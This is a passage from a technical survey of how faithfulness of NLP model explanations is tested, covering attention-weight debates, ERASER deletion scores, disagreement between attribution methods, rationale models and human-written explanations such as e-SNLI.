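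When designers call a model inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that still needs to be tested in the same way as any other explanation.

They also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. To show why, they invent a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. Users who accept every answer get 80 right. Users who find the highlighted punctuation odd and reverse the label whenever they see it get all 100 right. The highlights improve users' accuracy but contain no information about which words affected the model.

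Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme. But if a system's explanations look even slightly better when its answers are correct, users will do better with them, whether or not the explanations are faithful. User studies can still show whether explanations benefit people, which is a separate question from whether they are faithful.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests depended on three assumptions, mostly unstated. They spelled out the assumptions but did not endorse them, and each one fails in some cases.

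The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It justifies testing an explanation method by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions and then explaining both. The method fails if the explanations differ. The assumption also justifies checking explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as small decision trees, by counting how often they agree with the model. For other explanations, people can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.

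This assumption fails when different calculations give the same answers. If the reviews in a collection that contain "superb" are exactly the ones with an exclamation mark, a classifier that uses the word and one that uses the mark will give every review the same label. Accurate explanations of the two classifiers would differ, and the test would wrongly count this difference against the explanation method.

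Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers can therefore make a small change that doesn't affect the output, such as replacing "film" with "movie", and reject an explanation method if its explanation changes substantially. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. A model may also reach the same output through different reasoning. If a classifier returns 0.90 whenever it finds "superb" and otherwise weighs all the words, replacing "superb" with "excellent" might leave the score at 0.90 even though an accurate explanation would have to change.

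Highlighting words makes sense only under the *linearity assumption*, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Under this assumption, deleting the most important words should change the output, and researchers have used this idea to score explanations. But the effect of one word often depends on another. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 for a review that contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and 0.20 for any other. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so each seems to contribute zero. Yet deleting both lowers the score by 0.70, which cannot happen if the two contributions are independent and each is zero.

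In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran experiments to demonstrate faults of this general kind. They urged researchers to stop pursuing better results on unreliable tests and work on reducing these faults.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness in NLP concerned attention weights, which many researchers had treated as a ready-made explanation. In the networks at issue, a component called an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, *h_t*, which usually also reflects the words around it. The attention mechanism gives each list a positive weight, *α_t*, and the weights add up to 1. The network then computes a weighted sum and bases its prediction on that:

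$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat{y}=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters of the last layer, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. For the film review, "superb" might get a weight of 0.55, "thin" 0.20, "but" 0.10 and the other six words 0.025 each (invented figures). Shading each word by its weight would make it look as if the network relied mostly on "superb".

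Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains a model's predictions on tasks including sentiment analysis, medical record classification, question answering and natural language inference. They reasoned that if it does, attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

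In the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly, and the other on how much the output changed when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44, so the two rankings put roughly 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On one class of newsgroup posts, τ was only 0.07.

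Agreement on the film reviews rose to about 0.67 in a simpler network whose encoder handles each word separately. This suggests that much of the problem comes from mixing information between words before applying attention. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients aren't a perfect measure of importance either, but they think poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who relies on attention.

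Jain and Wallace next changed the weights in trained networks by hand. For one film review that included the words "what a waste of time", the network gave "waste" a high weight and returned 0.01 for "positive". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of just 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. They found a set that emphasised "was", and the output was still 0.01.

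For many other texts, though not all, the weights could be changed without changing the prediction. When a network had identified a patient as diabetic from medical records, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words strongly indicate diabetes.

The formula helps explain why such different weights can be interchangeable. If each word's list would produce a score between 0.01 and 0.02 on its own, no choice of weights can produce a score outside that range. The words' scores can be this close when the encoder has spread information about "waste" to the words around it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites research that found that the lists for different words are very similar in networks of this type.

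### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Finding such weights was also easy, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so there were 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Even if other weights would give the same prediction, attention could still be one valid explanation among several.

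Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran tests of their own. They trained networks that had to give every word equal weight, to see whether attention was needed at all. They also trained an adversary, a network that copies the original's predictions across a whole dataset while making its attention weights as different as it can. Its training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

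where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on changing the weights.

Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights pick out useful words, this model should do well. The table shows F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

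| Dataset | Original network | Equal weights | Simple model with original's weights | Simple model with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights made little difference to performance on SST, and even less on one of the two news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped for this reason. Attention can't explain much about a network's predictions if the network performs almost as well with equal weights.

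The adversary's results partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim. On IMDb it scored 0.905, as good as the original model, with very different attention weights. But changing the weights made its predictions match the original's less closely than the earlier search had suggested, and the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple model on three of the four datasets. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter for the task. This doesn't prove that they were faithful, because the words that help the simple model need not be the ones the original model relied on.

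Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between these runs, so the altered weights that Jain and Wallace had found for such patients were less remarkable than they seemed. They concluded that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, but anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

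Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace used the prediction assumption, because they kept the text and the output nearly the same and got different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, comparing two trained networks that made the same predictions.

Neither assumption is safe here, because attention weights are part of the calculation. Changing them changes the calculation, so the original and altered weights could each be accurate for the network that used them. The experiments show that a prediction doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, but they don't show whether the original network relied on "waste".

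### Attention in language models

The networks in this dispute each had a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, have many in each layer, called attention heads. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it has 512 sets of attention weights.

Bastings and Filippova thought that developers should stop using attention to find out which input words mattered. Attention weights describe only one step of the calculation, and the network may already have mixed information from different words by then. Other methods follow the whole calculation from input to output. Bastings and Filippova also questioned the choice of task, because making all the attention weights equal badly damages machine translation but barely affects text classification. Findings about classifiers may therefore not apply to tasks where attention is essential.

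Later work found a use for attention after all. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to know which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer. Averaging the weights over all heads, a common approach, was quite inaccurate for some models. They instead learned how far to rely on each head:

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

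Here *w_i* is the influence score for part *s_i* of the prompt, and *θ* is the reliance on head *h* in layer *ℓ*. To set these values, the researchers deleted random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. On new prompts, the scores predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that need dozens of extra runs for every prompt. Attention contains information about influence, but finding the heads that carry it took 64,000 runs of the model.

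Other recent results are less favourable. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made small language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which earlier work had linked to the use of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions didn't improve overall, and one model may have got worse. They conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the behaviour they report involved distances of 40 to 90.

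*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how a model responds when a prompt forbids a certain word. Among the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, the share of attention on it was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Displaying these attention weights wouldn't have helped anyone tell the two outcomes apart.

Researchers still present attention as an explanation, and sometimes they test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences in a legal case led to a prediction, then removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes.

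### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

The attention dispute followed a pattern that Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive. Researchers proposed a method, then others found a case where it failed and declared it unfaithful. Such a case nearly always exists, because an explanation simple enough for people to read must leave out part of what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

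Jacovi and Goldberg suggested two ways to measure how faithful an explanation method is. Researchers could measure it for a particular model and task, since a method might work well for film reviews and badly for question answering. Or they could measure it for particular kinds of input, or even single inputs, so that a user would know which explanations to rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact definitions to others.

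*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) gives a later definition that concerns only order. It calls an explanation method "order-faithful" if, whenever one change to the input affects the model more than another, the method also ranks that change higher. This is easier to satisfy than exact agreement, but it is still a yes-or-no criterion.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a graded score. They delete random parts of a prompt, rank the deletions by predicted and by actual effect, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a method scores 0.8 if it swaps the middle two of four deletions but ranks the others correctly.

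A score like this lets researchers compare methods, but how high it needs to be depends on the use. A developer looking for words like "Posting" can tolerate some false leads because she can test each one, whereas the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example cannot test the explanation he is given. The score also adds the separate effects of each part, so it has the same weakness as the linearity assumption.

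### When the same question gets different answers

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the three assumptions don't suit LLMs. They focus mainly on self-explanations, which need their own tests, but their objections apply more widely.

LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt because programs usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities. This undermines the model assumption, under which identical predictions indicate identical reasoning, since even a single model's predictions can differ from one run to the next.

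It also makes single comparisons unreliable. Suppose a model calls a review positive in 90% of runs, whether or not a certain word is deleted. If researchers run the model once with the word and once without it, the answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and they may wrongly conclude that the word mattered. With 100 runs of each version, the two shares of positive answers will usually be within about 8 percentage points of each other. Repeating the runs makes testing more expensive, but it deals with much of this objection. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities directly may need fewer runs.

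The prediction assumption is problematic because a change as small as removing a comma can alter an LLM's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure this sensitivity separately. For instance, researchers could compare the effect of deleting a supposedly important word with the effect of harmless edits to the same prompt.

They challenge the linearity assumption by pointing out that LLMs may still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. They recognise that this can also be a successful test result, since an explanation that credits those words looks wrong if the prediction stays the same without them. But an LLM may have relied on "superb" when the word was there and used something else when it was removed, such as what it had learned about the film in training. The test can't distinguish this from a case where the explanation was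 wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers would still need to test faithfulness.

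## Testing explanations that highlight words

To test whether highlighted words mattered to a model, a researcher can delete them and run the model again. This makes highlights easier to test for faithfulness than written explanations. The standard tests date from 2019. Researchers now use them on large language models, although several studies have found serious faults in the tests.

### How methods choose the words

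Many methods leave the model unchanged and score each word afterwards. LIME fits a weighted sum to the results of many random deletions. Word omission, a simpler method, deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes.

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to slight changes in the numbers that represent each word. A word represented by 300 numbers has 300 gradient values, which the method must reduce to one score. It can average them or take the length of the vector they form, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a word with two gradient values, +0.3 and −0.3, the average is 0 and the length is about 0.42. Another option, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding number for the word and adds up the results.

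When a network is already very confident, small changes may barely affect its output, so even important words can have gradients near zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an uninformative baseline *b*, such as all zeros, and moving towards the real text *x* in *m* steps. The score for word *i* uses the average gradient along the way:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\Bigl(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Bigr)\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

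In extract-then-predict models, one network, the selector, highlights part of the text as a rationale, and a second network, the classifier, predicts the label from that rationale alone. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei and colleagues (2016) trained such a model on labelled texts without any human-marked rationales.

### Comparing highlights with human ones

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven existing datasets into a common format and proposed standard scores for explanations. In each dataset, people had marked the text that justifies the correct answer.

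| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Judge a treatment's effect from a trial report | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a document | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer using several sentences | 303 | 0.73 |
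| CoS-E | Answer a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 16 | 0.74 |

Agreement between annotators is good but far from perfect, so even a careful person would not score 100% against these marks. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the agreement figure compares each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote, so two people would usually agree less with each other.

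Suppose a neural classifier gives the film review 0.90 for "positive". A method highlights "superb", while people marked "acting is superb". If *r* is the set of highlighted words and *h* the set that people marked, then:

$$P=\frac{|r\cap h|}{|r|}=\frac{1}{1}=1\qquad R=\frac{|r\cap h|}{|h|}=\frac{1}{3}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=0.5\qquad \text{IOU}=\frac{|r\cap h|}{|r\cup h|}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of highlighted words that people also marked. Recall, *R*, is the share of the words people marked that the method also highlighted, and token F1 combines the two. Intersection over union (IOU) measures how much two passages overlap. ERASER counts a highlighted passage as a match only if its IOU is above 0.5, so highlighting only "superb" counts as a miss. Highlighting "is superb" would raise the IOU to 2/3 and count as a match, although "is" adds no useful information.

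The F1 of 0.5 supports the claim that the highlight partly matches the evidence people would give, but it is not evidence of what the classifier did. Some of the human marks are also incomplete, because annotators often stopped once they had marked enough text to justify the answer, so a method can lose points for highlighting good evidence that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller marks for several datasets to reduce this problem.

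### Deleting the highlighted words

ERASER has two scores for faithfulness. Both use *m*, the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Here *x* is the whole text, *x* ∖ *r* is the text without the highlighted words, and *r* is the highlighted words alone. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the right words should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to keep it up.

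If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35 without "superb", comprehensiveness is 0.55, which supports the claim that the output for this review depends on that word. If "superb" alone gives a probability of 0.86, sufficiency is 0.04, which supports the claim that the word is nearly enough to produce the output. Other words may still matter. "Thin" may well have lowered the probability. And as the failures of the linearity assumption showed, when two words do the same job, deleting either one may change nothing.

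Comprehensiveness and sufficiency distinguish cases that comparison with human marks does not. Highlighting "superb" to explain the comma-counting classifier's output still gets an F1 of 0.5 against the human marks, but comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is a poor 0.60, because the word alone contains no comma.

Methods that score every word leave open how many words to delete. ERASER therefore averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In the form that later studies use, the average for comprehensiveness is

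$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{q\in\{1,5,10,20,50\}}\bigl(m(x)-m(x\setminus r_q)\bigr)$$

where *r_q* is the top *q*% of words. The film review has nine words, so with rounding up, the three smallest sizes all delete just one word, 20% deletes two and 50% deletes five. If the falls in probability are 0.55 three times, then 0.57 and 0.50, the average is 0.54. On a text this short, the top word largely determines the result.

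DeYoung and colleagues compared methods on the Movie Reviews dataset, using a single BERT-based classifier. The column for human marks gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks the words people marked near the top.

| Method | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
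| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three real methods, attention matched people best but had the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME matched people worst and had the highest. In the extreme case of Evidence Inference, attention scored 0.506 for matching human marks, compared with 0.014 for random scores, but deleting the words it picked had almost no effect (−0.002). That classifier was poor at its task, however, and DeYoung and colleagues found that the faithfulness scores barely distinguish between methods on such models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) still describes the methods' behaviour on poorly performing models as underresearched.

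### Text unlike anything in training

Without "superb", the review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is". People rarely write reviews like that, so the classifier has probably learned nothing about them. The probability it assigns may fall because the evidence is gone or because the sentence is incomplete.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a more careful version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, the deletion certainly caused the fall, but that a model's response to text unlike its training data depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from. They imagine a classifier trained on single words and tested by replacing each word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, so the classifier's output for it is arbitrary.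 If that output were 0.20 after one training run and 0.70 after another, a word with a probability of 0.90 would have a comprehensiveness of 0.70 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, although both classifiers had learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removing words, including cutting them out, replacing them with the mask symbol and setting their vectors to zero. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. With BERT on sentences from film reviews, setting the vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol did. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the removal method, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

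Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts too, by adding a copy of each training text with the same label and at least half its words removed at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete text rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness usually fell, for example from 52.0 to 36.3 points out of 100 for LIME on BoolQ, so part of the original score probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with incomplete text. The remedy works only for developers who can retrain the model, and the retrained model differs somewhat from the one they set out to explain.

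The same study also compared LIME with a crude random search, which tests random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best. With the same amount of computation, the search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. It had an advantage because it optimizes the score directly. Hase and colleagues accept this if the model has trained on incomplete text, but on ordinary models a search can also find word sets that score well because the model behaves oddly when given fragments.

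### High scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to distinguish between whole texts, texts without their highlighted words, and highlighted words alone, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual answer. It returns a probability of 0 for the original label when the highlighted words are missing, and 1 when the input contains only the highlighted words.

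A perfect detector would leave the film review's score at 0.90 and "superb" as the highlight, but it would raise comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.90, the maximum possible. The real detectors made some mistakes. The table gives comprehensiveness on Movie Reviews.

| Method | Ordinary classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
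| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights with the wrapper scored better than every real method without it. Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores of ordinary models are wrong. But it does show that the scores are unsuitable for a leaderboard, since a developer could reach the top without improving any explanation.

### Methods that disagree

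Different methods often highlight different words for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to one sentence from a film review. The gradient's length gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

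Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, ranked the words in 500 texts from each of five datasets with attention and five other methods, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. On IMDb film reviews, τ between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. The two methods put about 83% of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM and 55% for the transformer, where chance would give 50%.

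Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes and LIME measures the effect of removing words. This doesn't explain disagreement between two approximations of SHAP, because both estimate the same unique scores, which take too much computation to calculate exactly. The τ between them was only 0.11 on DistilBERT for the same reviews.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement a reader would notice. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including the many pairs that hardly matter and whose order is close to arbitrary. Neely and colleagues show a sentence for which most of the methods highlight roughly the same words, yet the average τ is 0.01. Comparing only the *k* highest-scoring words avoids this problem, but someone has to choose *k*. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023)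 estimates *k* instead of fixing it in advance. But Neely and colleagues cite work that found widespread disagreement with both fixed and variable *k*.

They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by whether it agrees with other methods. Disagreement with other methods was part of the case against attention in the attention dispute. They propose instead that people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the intended use. This tests plausibility, so it can't show which method is faithful.

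### Tests that disagree

The tests also conflict. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) applied four explanation methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency test ranked LIME last and word omission first. Another test, which counts how many top words must be removed to change the predicted label, ranked LIME first and word omission last.

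To compare the tests, Chan and colleagues needed pairs of explanations in which one was almost certainly more faithful. They paired explanations from real methods with random scores and recorded how often each test rated the real one as more faithful, a measure they call diagnosticity. The table gives each test's average diagnosticity for BERT on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each, and the average number of times the model has to run.

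| Test | Prefers the real explanation | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

The last test does badly because deleting one word seldom changes the label, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did at least as well as slower alternatives. But both measures scored random numbers at least as high as the real explanation in roughly a quarter of cases. Researchers also use these tests to choose between serious methods, which is harder than telling a real explanation from random numbers. The comparison may also favour tests that remove words, because LIME and word omission, two of the methods that supplied the "real" explanations, work the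 same way.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to improve the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. The usual versions delete or keep whole words and treat all words above the cut-off alike. The "soft" versions hide random parts of the list of numbers representing each word, and the amount hidden depends on the word's importance score. This raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The improved figures are close to the 0.5 that a coin toss would give if there were no ties, and explanation methods still ranked differently on the two scores.

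### Models that select their own evidence

Extract-then-predict models seem to avoid these problems because the classifier receives only the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues treated such models as faithful by construction and scored only how well the models' rationales matched human ones.

At the TrustNLP workshop, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) argued against this in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. A selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the answer itself and encode it in the words it selects. Suppose it selects the first word of a review it judges positive and the first two words of one it judges negative. For the film review it selects "The", and the classifier learns that a single word means "positive". The model may be very accurate, and the classifier saw nothing but the rationale, yet the rationale makes no sense to a person. A selector that passed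 on the three most positive words instead would look sensible but hide its reasoning just as well.

This example is hypothetical, so Zheng and colleagues also examined two trained models. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes involved words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten of a model's real decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

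The results show that people couldn't predict what the selectors would choose, but unstable rationales don't prove that a selector is passing on coded answers. Both models were weak, with under 50% accuracy on a five-way task. EVAL-X, a check designed to catch coded answers, also failed. It gives the rationale to a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, that should be unable to decode the answer. Hsia and colleagues defeated the check by selecting the ten words most typical of the label the original model had already predicted. The separate model got 83.7% of labels right from these words, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to pass.

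Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, made it harder for a model to pass on coded answers through its rationale. Their model reads each sentence of a document separately, predicts an answer from each and keeps the one it is most confident in. On MultiRC, where every question needs at least two sentences, it got 66.8% right from a single sentence, compared with 67.7% for a BERT model that read everything. Its chosen sentences matched the human ones poorly, with an F1 of 21.4 out of 100 that varied widely between training runs. An odd rationale is still informative here, because it suggests that the model can answer many of the questions by a shortcut. The design does worse on texts with evidence for both sides, such as Movie Reviews, where its accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for BERT.

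### Planting a known shortcut

If researchers put the reason for a model's answers into its training data, they know what a faithful explanation should highlight. Bastings and colleagues did this with made-up tokens. In the simplest version, they copied some training texts, inserted one of two tokens at a random place in each copy and set the label according to the token. In a harder version, they inserted both tokens and set the label according to which came first. The altered copies made the training set 20% larger.

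They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On new texts labelled by the planted rule, models trained on the mixed data got nearly 100% right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers. The table shows, for short film-review sentences, the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top of its ranking.

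| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM when order mattered. Scores also depended on each method's settings. The first two rows use the same gradients, but positive and negative values can cancel when averaged, which doesn't happen when the gradient's length is used. The figures for integrated gradients use the mask symbol as BERT's baseline. With zeros instead, the method's score for one token falls from 0.71 to 0.29.

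This test gives stronger evidence than a deletion score because the correct answer is known. But it covers only a narrow case. A made-up token that always decides the label is simpler than a real shortcut such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data, and highlights may not reveal shortcuts that involve grammar or overlap between sentences. The method that does best on BERT may not do best on a current language model, so developers would have to repeat the test on the kind of model they use. Idahl and colleagues had argued for similar tests at the first TrustNLP workshop in 2021 but, as Bastings and colleagues note, reported no experiments.

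### Deletion tests on current language models

Researchers have applied the ERASER scores to LLMs with few changes. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects language models, deletes or keeps the 10% to 50% of tokens that LIME and a version of SHAP rank highest. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the soft versions as well as the original scores, because deleting whole words may produce unfamiliar text.

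Deletion tests are also hard to interpret when an LLM generates text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests which prompt sentences led to a passage of output by removing them and checking whether the model still produces the same content. Removal had a limited effect for every method tested, because models can fill the gap from what they learned in training. As with deleted sentiment words, a small effect doesn't show that the explanation was wrong.

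Papers also define the scores differently. In that study, a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of ERASER, because both scores measure how much of the output is preserved. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted label changes instead of using probabilities. It also deletes the same number of distinct tokens for every type of explanation, since an explanation that highlights more text would otherwise have an advantage.

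*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts an attribution method as faithful only if the method's scores predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. The second condition makes the remedy of Hase and colleagues part of the definition. By this standard, deletion tests on an ordinary model can't establish faithfulness, however good the results.

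Tests for written explanations have done no better so far. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) adapted diagnosticity to these tests by editing models so that one explanation in each pair was faithful and the other was not. Every test they tried often failed to beat a random baseline.

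## Testing explanations that models write

Deletion tests don't apply directly to written explanations, which may paraphrase the input, draw on background knowledge or connect two words with an argument that isn't in the text. Researchers first needed models that could write explanations, and many early models learned to do so from reasons that people had written.

### People's reasons as training data

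Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI* by having 6,325 crowd workers explain the answers in SNLI, the inference dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues had found giveaways. A worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a reason that used at least half of the highlighted words. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker's reason for "contradiction" was that holding a stick implies using hands. The dataset has at least one explanation for each of about 570,000 pairs.

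Correct explanations were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone than correct labels. A network given only the hypotheses got 66 of the first 100 test labels right but only about 7 of the explanations. A good explanation is therefore some evidence that a model has used both sentences, though the model could still have chosen its label by a shortcut.

Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to predict a label and explain it, and its accuracy stayed at about 84%. They first graded the explanations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts. The network scored 22.4, almost the same as the 22.5 for a third worker's explanation compared with those of two other workers. But when the researchers read the network's explanations for the 80 of 100 test pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only 35% of them correct. They concluded that BLEU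 was unreliable for this task. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that papers using e-SNLI compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand instead.

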